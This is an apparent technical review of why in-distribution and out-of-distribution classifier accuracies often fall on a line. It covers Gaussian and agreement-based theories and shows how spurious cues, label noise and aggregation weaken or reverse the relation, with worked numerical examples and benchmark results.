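Here ε is an error rate. The divergence d is small when every pair of classifiers in H disagrees roughly equally often on both distributions. The term λ is the lowest combined error that any one classifier in H achieves on the two distributions. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that training on the source alone is then unlikely to give low error on the target, even if the divergence is zero.

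If the last two terms add up to 0.2, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy must score at least 70% on the OOD test, and one with 95% must score at least 75%. But the weaker classifier could still score 99% and the stronger one 76%. To explain a line, a theory needs assumptions about how the shift affects different models, as well as about the size of the shift.

### Skill and difficulty

Recht and colleagues sketched one such theory alongside their rebuilt ImageNet test. Every image has a difficulty τ, every classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v², the classifier's accuracy on the whole set is

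$$\text{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{s - m}{\sqrt{v^2 + 1}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, accuracy is therefore a straight-line function of skill. This is true of both tests, so each accuracy is also a straight-line function of the other, with

$$\text{slope} = \sqrt{\frac{v_{\text{ID}}^2 + 1}{v_{\text{OOD}}^2 + 1}}, \qquad \text{intercept} = \frac{m_{\text{ID}} - m_{\text{OOD}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{OOD}}^2 + 1}}$$

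In this model, harder images lower the line, and a wider spread of difficulty flattens it. Recht and colleagues stressed that they did not mean the model as the true explanation. It assumes that images have the same order of difficulty for every classifier, which is most of what needs explaining. Miller and colleagues add that nobody knows what the difficulty of a real image corresponds to.

### Two classes of Gaussian data

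Miller and colleagues started from the data instead. In their model, an example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d numerical features x. The features of each class form a round cloud, centered on μ for one class and on −μ for the other:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

A linear classifier has a weight vector θ and answers with the sign of θᵀx, so it is right whenever y·θᵀx is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. The ID accuracy is the probability that it exceeds zero:

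$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

The shift changes the class center and the noise:

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

An α below 1 moves the classes closer together, and a γ above 1 makes the data noisier. Δ is a random direction of length 1, and β sets how far the center moves that way. Putting μ′ and σ′ into the accuracy formula and taking the probit gives

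$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term on the right is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second is each model's deviation from it, and depends on the cosine of the angle between the model's weights and the random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. The theorem of Miller and colleagues makes this exact. With probability at least 1 − δ,

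$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The simulation used α = 0.7 and γ = 1. An ID accuracy of 90% is 1.28 on the probit scale. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which converts back to an OOD accuracy of about 81.5%. The same calculation converts an ID accuracy of 95% to an OOD accuracy of about 87.5%.

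The simulation also had 100,000 features, β = 0.5 and σ of about 0.032. With these values, a model typically lies 0.05 from the line on the probit scale, or a little over one percentage point at an OOD accuracy of 81.5%. With only 1,000 features, the typical deviation would be 0.5, and a classifier with 90% ID accuracy could easily score anywhere from 65% to 92% on the OOD test. Extending the bound to N models loosens it only slightly, because ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2N/δ).

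The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but nearest neighbors and random forests followed the same line in the simulation. The model is less informative about where a line lies. Every line it produces has a zero intercept and so passes through 50% on both tests, whereas the line through AlexNet and ResNet-152 in the ImageNet replication had an intercept of about −0.31.

### When the shift is related to what the model learned

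The deviation stays small only because Δ is independent of θ. This condition holds for any classifier trained only on ID data if the shift does not depend on the classifier. It also explains the finding that model size, training time and the amount of ID data move models along the line but not off it, since they change θ without making it depend on Δ.

An adversary can break the independence by choosing the shift after seeing the model. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues pointed Δ against one classifier's weights and gave it a length of only 0.03. A random shift of length 1 would have a component of about 0.003 along those weights, roughly a tenth as much. A targeted classifier with 90% ID accuracy would fall to about 66% instead of 81.5%. Real networks behave similarly. When Miller and colleagues wrote, ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers got 0 to 10% of images right under a standard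 adversarial attack. A network trained to resist the attack got about 65% right and still scored 91% on unaltered images, so no single line can fit both kinds of model.

Pretraining can break the independence in a way that improves OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution whose center had also moved along Δ. This tilted the classifiers' weights towards Δ, which raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy, and each amount of extra data produced its own roughly straight line. CLIP's position above the ImageNet line fits this account. So does a result on satellite images, where classifiers built on CLIP's features stayed close to the ordinary line, perhaps because CLIP's web data contain few such images. But extra data do not always carry information about the shift. One CIFAR-10 model was also trained on images from the much larger collection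 that both CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set came from, and it fell exactly on the line of models trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Miller and colleagues suspect that using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to select the extra images had reduced their diversity.

### When the noise changes shape

The line can also fail when the shift has nothing to do with the model. So far the noise has been equally strong in every direction. Suppose instead that it has a covariance matrix Σ, with some features noisier than others, and that the shift adds equal noise of variance τ² to all of them. The noise variance in the classifier's output then grows by the factor

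$$\frac{\theta^\top(\Sigma + \tau^2 I)\,\theta}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta} = 1 + \frac{\tau^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}$$

This factor depends on θ, so different classifiers lose different amounts of accuracy. In the simulation, 490 features had variance 1/2, ten had variance 1/200, and the shift added 1/8 to each variance. The shift multiplies the variance by 26 for a classifier that uses only the ten low-variance features, but by only 1.25 for one that uses only the other 490. If both start at 90% ID accuracy, the first drops to about 60% and the second to about 87%. ID training favors heavy reliance on the low-variance features, while L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, discourages it. In the simulation, the linear models with strong OOD accuracy were those with more L2 regularization.

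Miller and colleagues tested this idea on real images. Adding independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images had produced one of the worst fits in their study, with an R² of 0.44. When they instead added noise of similar strength with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93 for the same models. This is good evidence for the theory, which had predicted the direction of the change before they created the new shift, but it concerns one kind of corruption on one dataset. They also found that every corruption they compared gave a straighter line on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and could not explain why. And they could not derive from the theory that fog would leave CIFAR-10 models on a line while pixel noise would scatter them.

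### Models that succeed on the same examples

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that classifiers tend to get the same images right, and make no assumptions about the shape of the data. On ImageNet, two models are both right or both wrong about 25 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent.

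Their condition on the models is that a stronger model rarely misses an image that a weaker one gets right. Among 66 ImageNet models, the probability of such a miss was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. In the ideal case the probability is zero, so each model gets right every image that any weaker model does. For three such models, the middle one's lead in accuracy over the weakest is the share of images that the middle one gets right and the weakest gets wrong. If the shift multiplies this lead and the strongest model's lead over the middle one by the same factor, the three dots lie on a straight line.

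Mania and Sra therefore also require that the shift not change these shares too unevenly. Let A be the event that certain of the three models are right and the rest wrong, P(A) its ID probability and Q(A) its OOD probability. Then

$$(1-\delta_1)P(A) - \nu_1 \le Q(A) \le (1+\delta_2)P(A) + \nu_2$$

must hold for every such event except those where all three models agree in being right or wrong. These exceptions are harmless because they move all three dots up or down together. For ImageNet and its rebuilt test, Mania and Sra checked all 274,560 events for the 66 models. The condition held with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008, so apart from a small allowance, no probability fell by more than 31% or rose by more than 38%.

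Neither condition is enough by itself, as their calculations for three models with 60%, 70% and 80% ID accuracy show.

| Conditions | OOD accuracies | Middle model's distance from the line through the others |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger models get everything right that weaker ones do; no limit on the shift | 50%, 90%, 90% (constructed example) | 20 points |
| Independent errors; shift within the ImageNet limits | 64.6%, 57.3%, 82.6% (constructed example) | 16.3 points |
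| Stronger models get everything right that weaker ones do; shift within the ImageNet limits | Any allowed values | At most 5.5 points |

If a stronger model can miss up to 5% of the images that a weaker one gets right, the limit rises from 5.5 to 8.4 points. Moving the line towards the middle model halves this to 4.2. For comparison, the largest deviation in the ImageNet data was 4.4 points from a line on ordinary axes and 1 point from a line on the probit scale.

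In the Gaussian model, the probit scale follows from the shape of the data, but Mania and Sra think its excellent fit may be a coincidence. Two straight line segments on ordinary axes fit the ImageNet data almost as well, with an R² of 0.997 compared with 0.998 for the probit line. They also suggest that CLIP can lie above the line because the images it gets right differ from those earlier models get right, but they did not test this.

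Mania and Sra's account does not explain why models succeed on the same images. The cause might be the training data, the type of model or something else. The account is also hard to use for forecasting, because checking the condition on the shift requires labeled OOD images, and anyone who has those can measure OOD accuracy directly. For some shifts, the condition is also hard to meet. For CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test, δ₂ had to be 1.7, which makes the guarantee weak even though the observed line is very straight. Mania and Sra attribute the high value to rare events and note that their argument still holds with some violations.

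### Later theory

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, asked when a better ID score guarantees a better OOD score. They studied linear models with L2 regularization and Gaussian features, in the limit of very many features and training examples. If the shift introduces no features that were absent from training, the two classification error rates e satisfy

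$$\ln\tan(\pi e_{\text{OOD}}) = \ln\tan(\pi e_{\text{ID}}) + c$$

This is a straight line on a scale very close to the probit scale. The constant c is positive when the shift gives more weight to features that the model learned poorly. With c = 0.8, 90% ID accuracy corresponds to 80% OOD accuracy. The relation does not depend on the amount of training data, label noise, regularization strength or training loss, much as Miller and colleagues observed. If the shift does introduce new features, OOD error levels off above zero even as ID error approaches zero.

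The guarantee holds for the error rate, the share of wrong answers, but in simulations it failed for logistic loss and hinge loss, which developers often minimize in training and track on held-out data. LeJeune and colleagues therefore advise comparing models by error rate. The guarantee can also fail with other kinds of regularization. In an experiment with two sets of handwritten digits, different networks followed different curves, and the theory fitted all of them well except the curve for a ResNet-50.

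*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a related pattern that still lacks a full explanation. Agreement is the share of test examples on which two neural networks give the same answer. When OOD agreement is plotted against ID agreement for many pairs of networks, the points also fall on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so developers can use it to estimate OOD accuracy when they have only unlabeled OOD data. But the match between the two lines seems specific to neural networks, whereas nearest-neighbor models and random forests also follow the accuracy line.

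More recent work examines when the line should not appear. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, studied linear classifiers that put weight on many irrelevant features, under shifts that tend to push against those weights. They proved that errors become almost certain as the number of such features grows, provided that the classifier's correct answers were not too clear-cut to begin with. The effects of the shift add up, whereas in the Gaussian model they largely cancel because a random shift pushes with some weights and against others. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived conditions under which a shift properly tests reliance on spurious features, cues that predict the answer only in the training source. Under those conditions, a strong rising line should not appear.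 Most leading benchmarks show one, so Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that they are poor tests of such reliance. On this view, the lines partly reflect which shifts researchers chose for their benchmarks.

### Agents that influence what they see

A classifier's answer has no effect on the next image, so every classifier in a scatter plot is tested on the same two distributions. But an agent's actions affect what it observes next, so two agents tested on the same levels can visit different rooms and meet different enemies. Under a shift, each agent may need its own α, β and γ, in which case their points need not fall on the same line.

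The independence assumption is also harder to defend in reinforcement learning. An engineer may change the friction of a simulated floor without knowing anything about the agent, but the agent's mistakes then determine where it ends up. If it slips into positions it rarely saw in training, it will probably act worse there and slip further. The shift in its observations then depends on its weaknesses, even though the change in friction did not. Training raises a similar problem because two agents that explore differently collect different experience from the same level generator, and in supervised learning, models trained on different data often fall on different lines.

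Long episodes magnify small differences in per-action accuracy. Suppose a level takes 100 correct actions in a row, and two agents each choose correctly 99.9% of the time, so both solve about 90% of held-out levels. If a shift lowers one agent's accuracy to 99.5% and the other's to 99%, they solve about 61% and 37% of the new levels. A half-point difference per action becomes a 24-point difference in levels solved. The more accurate agent still solves more levels, so in such a task rankings could hold even where a fitted line predicts scores badly.

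Mania and Sra's conditions carry over to reinforcement learning more easily, at least for tasks that an agent either solves or fails. A whole level can take the place of an image, and researchers could count how often a stronger agent fails a level that a weaker one solves. The condition on the shift is harder to meet. In CoinRun, for example, the training generator would very rarely produce a level that a coin-seeking agent solves but an agent that just runs right fails. A generator that placed coins elsewhere would often produce such levels.

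## How the relation weakens or reverses

A model can get a high ID score without learning the task if it relies on a shortcut that happens to work in the training source. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognize collapsed lungs on X-rays that picked up on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. The tube is a good clue on held-out X-rays from the same collection, but untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis, have no tube. The tube is a spurious feature, a cue that may stop working outside the training source.

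### A cue against a sound feature

A toy case shows when such a cue reverses the relation between ID and OOD scores. Suppose a classifier decides a share w of its cases by a cue and the rest by a sound feature, which is right 80% of the time in every source. The cue is right 95% of the time in the training source and a fraction q of the time after the shift. Then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = 0.80 + 0.15\,w, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = 0.80 + (q - 0.80)\,w$$

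Raising w from 0 to 1 always raises ID accuracy from 80% to 95%. What happens to OOD accuracy depends on q.

| How often the cue is right OOD | OOD accuracy at w = 0 | at w = 0.5 | at w = 1 | OOD change per ID point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 82.5% | 85% | +0.33 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 70% | 80% | 75% | 70% | −0.67 |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% | −4 |

Whether in-distribution and OOD accuracy are positively or negatively correlated depends on whether the cue still predicts the label better than the sound feature after the shift. If the cue's accuracy drops from 95% to 85% but remains higher than the sound feature's, the models that use the cue most are still the best on both tests. If the cue is right only 70% of the time and the sound feature is more accurate, relying on the cue lowers OOD accuracy, even though it is still much better than guessing between two classes.

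The relation between ID and OOD accuracy depends as much on which models are plotted as on the shift. Suppose every model decides half its cases by the cue, which is right 95% of the time ID but only 20% OOD. Each model decides the other half by the reliable feature, with an accuracy that ranges from 70% to 90% across models. ID accuracy then runs from 82.5% to 92.5% and OOD accuracy from 45% to 55%, and the models fall on a straight rising line. The cue sharply lowers every model's OOD accuracy, but the plot doesn't show this because all the models rely on the cue equally.

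Researchers often use colored versions of handwritten digits to demonstrate the reversed relation, in which out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) discusses a version with three data sources. Color points to the right label in two of them, marked +90% and +80%, and to the wrong label in the third, marked −90%. Standard methods kept high accuracy in the first two sources and did badly in the third. Adding a +70% source left a wide gap between the worst source and the typical one. Adding a −80% source, where color also pointed to the wrong label, narrowed the gap considerably.

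Ordinary training can make a model rely on such a cue in more than one way. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) identifies two distortions that a cue can cause in a training set, one geometric and one statistical. Either one leads linear models trained by gradient descent to rely on the cue, even when the task is easy. In the tasks the paper considers, the failure disappears when neither distortion is present, but correcting one may leave the other in place.

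### Five patterns on the scatter plot

Wenzel and colleagues looked for such effects in a large 2022 study. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained models on many datasets, varied the architecture and other training choices, and plotted OOD against ID accuracy for each dataset. They found four patterns, but in none of them did OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) added this inverse pattern in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* and described a cause for each pattern.

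| Pattern | Proposed cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | Work on the ID score also pays off OOD |
| Vertical line | Underspecification | Models with the same high ID score differ widely OOD |
| Flat line at low OOD accuracy | Severe shift | Nothing the models learned carries over |
| No clear trend | Underspecification in a harder task, where training often settles on poorer solutions | Both scores vary, with little connection |
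| Falling line | Misspecification | The best ID model and the best OOD model are different models |

Underspecification means that several solutions fit the training data equally well but perform differently under shift. The toy case becomes underspecified with one change, so that the sound feature is right 95% of the time everywhere and the cue is right 95% of the time ID and 50% OOD. Every mixture of the two then scores 95% on the ID test, but OOD accuracy ranges from 95% down to 50%. Chance events in training, such as the random starting weights, can decide which solution a model learns. Teney and colleagues cite copies of the language model BERT that were trained with different random seeds. The copies had similar ID scores on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but their scores varied widely on HANS, a test designed to detect common shortcuts.

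Misspecification is worse for anyone who selects by ID score, because training then actively favors the wrong solution. Teney and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple linear model, which takes only a few lines in one dimension. Let x be the sound feature and z the cue, and let

$$y = x + \varepsilon, \qquad z = y + \alpha\eta$$

where y is the quantity to predict, ε and η are independent noise with variance 1, and α sets how noisy the cue is. A model that uses x alone has a mean squared error of 1 in every source. If α is 0.5 in training, the best linear rule is 0.2x + 0.8z, which cuts the ID error to 0.2. If α rises to 2 after the shift, the same rule has an error of 0.04 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.6. The cue never points the wrong way in this example. It only becomes noisier, and once α passes about 1.2 the model would have done better without it.

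Teney and colleagues also order the patterns by the size of the shift, from rising lines under mild shifts to falling lines under severe ones, and call this ordering informal. Size alone does not determine the pattern. New X-ray machines might change every pixel without making the tube a less useful clue, whereas giving the model only untreated patients removes the tube it relies on but changes little else in the images.

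### Tissue images from another hospital

The main real-data evidence that OOD accuracy can fall as ID accuracy rises comes from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. The classifier must distinguish tumor from normal tissue, and the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. The dataset's makers had already noticed that networks trained with different seeds had similar ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy, and in Wenzel and colleagues' plot the models formed a vertical line.

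Teney and colleagues took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different seeds. They froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer from random weights, with ten seeds for each network, scoring it after each of ten epochs. This gave 1,000 ordinary models. They then repeated the retraining with 24 last layers at a time and a penalty for being alike:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

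Here h is the frozen network's representation of image x, and g_i is the i-th of the 24 last layers. The gradient ∇g_i shows which parts of h most affect that layer's output. The product of two layers' gradients is large when both layers depend on the same parts of h, so the penalty pushes the layers towards different features.

Among the ordinary models, the seed for the last layer made little difference, but longer training was associated with higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy for nearly all of the ten networks. Their ID accuracies were so close together that the trend was often visible only on an enlarged plot. The diverse models covered a much wider range and clearly showed OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy to a peak, then falling as ID accuracy increased further. In Andreassen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, OOD accuracy had kept rising, but more slowly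 than the line predicted.

To explain why Wenzel and colleagues had missed this, Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, using only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs, and the vertical line reappeared. Differences between the networks had hidden the fall in OOD performance within each one. Testing more architectures may not help, since quite different networks can share the same biases and failures. Many studies also keep only the version of each model with the best ID score, so their results cover a narrow range of ID scores. Spawrious, a 2023 benchmark of spurious cues, reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance. Its baselines were tuned for ID accuracy and all scored 98 to 99% on the ID test, so, as Teney and colleagues point out, the design could not have shown a correlation.

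Few developers would train 24 classifiers to differ from one another and then deploy one with a lower ID score. Teney and colleagues set the strength of the penalty that makes the classifiers differ so as to get a wide range of ID accuracies. They applied it only to last layers because applying it to whole networks takes too much computation. The diverse models therefore show what can be learned from a network's features, but they don't show how likely a developer is to end up with such a model.

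Their tests on five other datasets are closer to practice. They used standard training and common variations, such as balancing the classes or blending pairs of training images, without a diversity penalty, and plotted every epoch of ten runs per method. Inverse correlations appeared to some extent in four of the five datasets. On research papers from different years, and on photographs of birds whose usual background misleads the model, the epoch with the best ID accuracy differed from the one with the best OOD accuracy. Every developer has to decide when to stop training, and some choose the wrong epoch by following ID accuracy.

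These results don't show how often OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, and Teney and colleagues say that the frequency is difficult to estimate. The best published methods for Camelyon17, which build in extra knowledge about the problem, exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in these experiments, so the trade-off isn't inherent to the task.

### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

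Wrong training labels can also make the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. Large datasets often contain wrong labels, and modern networks can fit all of them. Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect on satellite images in which the region helped predict the label. They gave each training image a wrong label with probability 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks of varying type, width and settings.

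ID and OOD accuracy were negatively correlated among networks that fitted every noisy label. With clean labels, the correlation was positive among networks that fitted every example, despite the regional cue. It was also positive, but weaker, among networks that did not fit all the noisy labels because they were small, stopped early or strongly regularized. On colored digits, the correlation was positive at low rates of label noise and negative at high rates. In these experiments, neither the cue alone nor noise that the networks did not memorize was enough to reverse the relation.

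To memorize a mislabeled training example, a network has to use details unrelated to the task, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. If someone has labeled a picture of an airport as a farm, for example, the relevant features still indicate "airport", so the network must give weight to unrelated details to answer "farm" for this picture and "airport" for similar ones. On ID images, these details vary as they did in training and do limited harm, but a distribution shift can change many of them at once.

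Suppose a linear classifier gives an example a score of 1, where any positive score is correct. It also puts a weight of 0.1 on each of k nuisance features. The shift pushes each feature against its weight by 0.2 on average, with random variation of standard deviation 1. The score then has a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean} = 1 - 0.02\,k, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = 0.1\sqrt{k}$$

The probability of a wrong answer is about 16% with 25 nuisance features, 84% with 100, and above 99.9% with 400. The push toward the wrong answer grows in proportion to the number of features, k, but the random variation grows only with the square root of k, so the push eventually outweighs it. This is the core of Sanyal and colleagues' theorem about irrelevant features.

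More data can lower OOD accuracy for the same reason. If 1% of labels are wrong, 100,000 examples contain 1,000 mistakes and a million contain 10,000, and a network needs more nuisance features to memorize the larger number. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy, but they lowered OOD accuracy when labels were noisy. Miller and colleagues had found that more data moved models up the line, raising both accuracies. The results differ because the models in the simulations fit wrong labels exactly.

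The theorem covers only shifts that, on balance, push against the model's weights. A shift that lowers every score also makes examples of the opposite class less likely to be misclassified, so the loss in overall accuracy is limited when the classes are equally common. A noise rate of 50% is also very high. *Understanding Domain Generalization*, a 2024 conference paper, added label noise to synthetic and real datasets and compared ordinary training with methods expected to resist the noise. Several of these methods were resistant in theory, but the experiments gave no clear evidence that this generally improved performance. Label noise can reverse the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but this is much less of a risk if training stops before the network has memorized every mislabeled example.

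### A curve instead of a line

Some shifts change only the proportions of groups that were already in the training data. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six datasets with two groups. In one, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, and the minority consisted of the exceptions. The majority made up 90% of the ID test and half of the OOD test, so

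$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = 0.9M + 0.1m, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = 0.5M + 0.5m$$

where M and m are the accuracies on the majority and the minority. Suppose a change to a model gains one point on the majority. ID accuracy still rises unless the minority loses more than nine points, but OOD accuracy falls as soon as the minority loses more than one. Any loss between one and nine points therefore moves the two scores in opposite directions.

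Liang and colleagues plotted models' minority accuracy against their majority accuracy and found that the models lay on a narrow curve, which they call a moon shape. Where a cue was present, minority accuracy fell as majority accuracy rose along one part of the curve, and both rose along another. Three hypothetical models illustrate this. The first scores 80% on the majority and 60% on the minority, the second 90% and 45%, and the third 96% and 70%. Their ID accuracies are 78%, 85.5% and 93.4%, and their OOD accuracies are 70%, 67.5% and 83%. Ranking the models by ID accuracy correctly puts the third first but reverses the OOD order of the other two.

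The cue causes much of the bend in the curve. Liang and colleagues built training sets from pictures of birds, horses, cars and planes. The model had to classify each picture as air or land, and could use whether it showed an animal or a vehicle as a cue. They changed only how strongly the cue correlated with the label, keeping the total at 10,000 images and the size of each class and group constant. The curve bent more as the correlation grew stronger. On the probit scale, datasets with a rare group but no cue gave a straight line, while those with a cue still gave a curve. The curve also appeared for networks trained from scratch and for three methods designed to handle distribution shifts.

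When the points lie close to a curve, someone who knows its shape can still predict one score from the other. Liang and colleagues found that assuming a straight line is likely to overestimate OOD accuracy when a cue is present. Estimates based on how often pairs of models agree on unlabeled data also tend to be too high, because models that share a cue make the same mistakes and the method treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

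### When the source of a text gives away its label

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, directly reversed a cue in medical notes and other texts to study provenance shift, in which the link between a text's source and its label changes after training. For example, a hospital might first collect notes from patients likely to abuse drugs and later switch to notes from all its patients. A classifier that has learned to associate the hospital's abbreviations with drug abuse may then report it too often.

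Tan and colleagues trained ordinary text classifiers to detect drug abuse, deaths in hospital and hate speech. Each dataset had two sources and two labels, all equally common overall. During training, the positive label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and the OOD test reversed these proportions. A classifier that recognized only the source would therefore score 80% ID and 20% OOD. On the group where each classifier did worst, OOD accuracy averaged 83% for drug abuse, 37% for deaths in hospital and 51% for hate speech. Even using the OOD test to choose the best checkpoint did not bring OOD performance near ID performance.

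Across five runs with different seeds, the ID score did not reliably predict the OOD score. However, runs of one method with the same settings differ little in ID score, so there was little basis for predicting their OOD scores. The result is a reason not to choose among repeated runs by ID score, but it does not show whether the ID score would rank different methods correctly.

The size of the shift was a much better predictor. Tan and colleagues tested the same trained models on many mixtures, from one extreme to the other, and the strength of the link between source and label explained most of the variation in OOD scores, with R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 for the three datasets. In the toy case, too, OOD accuracy is a linear function of q for a fixed w. A developer could measure this line before deployment to estimate later performance, but would need some labeled texts from the new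 setting to know how far the link had moved. In Tan and colleagues' study, simply discarding training texts until the label was equally common in both sources raised average OOD performance from 57% to 65%, more than any of the specialized methods did.

### Do the standard benchmarks contain harmful cues?

Methods designed to ignore such cues have mostly not beaten ordinary training on OOD benchmarks, though they should if the cues can do this much damage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under equal conditions and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best results of the time. Their test suite, DomainBed, became a standard. One reading of this result, and of the many cases where OOD performance rises with in-distribution performance, is that harmful cues are rare in practice.

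Salaudeen and colleagues see this as a fault in the benchmarks. They argue that ordinary training does well because the cues stay useful under the shifts in these datasets, so a model can rely on everything it has learned and still succeed. They call such a benchmark misspecified for testing resistance to spurious cues. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one condition for a proper test: the shift must reverse the cue or make it much noisier relative to its signal. In the examples above, a cue did harm by reversing when color pointed to the wrong digit, and by becoming noisier when α rose from 0.5 to 2.

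According to Stanford HAI, the image datasets the researchers examined came from DomainBed and WILDS, which includes Camelyon17. The researchers recommend choosing benchmarks on which out-of-distribution performance does not rise with in-distribution performance. They also recommend against averaging results across datasets, since an average can hide the few that test whether models rely on cues. They suggest building new benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change which cues go with which labels.

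The argument is convincing that if a cue helps on both tests, they can't be used to identify which models would cope without it. But a rising line is weaker evidence that a benchmark lacks harmful cues. In the toy case, models that all relied equally on a harmful cue still formed a perfect rising line, so the inference holds only if the models differ in how much they use the cue. Teney and colleagues' complaint about narrow samples of models applies here too.

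A benchmark without a linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy is not necessarily a good test either. The shift may be so severe that every model fails. In Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the covariance of pixel noise disrupted the trend, although the noise introduced no misleading cue. And if researchers select benchmarks because they lack a linear trend, the collection cannot show how often such trends fail in practice. Whether ID scores are a safe guide for a particular hospital depends on which cues will change there, and neither kind of benchmark can show which ones will.

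### Subsets where better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that harmful cues are present even in datasets with a rising line, but that averaging hides them. Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table that records which models classify which OOD images correctly. It then searches for a set of S images on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. Trying every set would take far too long, so each image j gets an adjustable weight s_j between 0 and 1, and the method minimizes

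$$\text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}\right) + \lambda\left(S - \sum_j s_j\right)^2$$

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Full OOD set | Largest subset with a negative correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
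| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, everyday objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, camera-trap photos | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD performance was 0.86 over the full set and −0.60 over the selected 77%. The signs differ because models with better ID performance tend to do better on the remaining 23% of images. If a better ID model scores one point lower on the 77%, it needs to score only about 3.4 points higher on the other 23% to have a higher overall score.

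Searching thousands of images for a negative correlation can produce one by chance, because some images will happen to favor the weaker models. The selected images also need not resemble anything a user would meet. In several checks, Salaudeen and colleagues selected images with one group of models and measured the correlation on a separate group. The negative correlation remained, which suggests that the selection had not merely exploited quirks of particular models. In the chest X-rays, it was weaker but still present when the two groups contained different families of networks.

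The selected images are also not just the hard ones. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets and was near zero among the images that models most often got wrong. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* explains that the researchers separated out the hard images to avoid confusing spurious cues with ordinary difficulty. Choosing the images least like the training data did not reproduce the effect either. The method selected subsets of different sizes independently, and they overlapped more than expected by chance.

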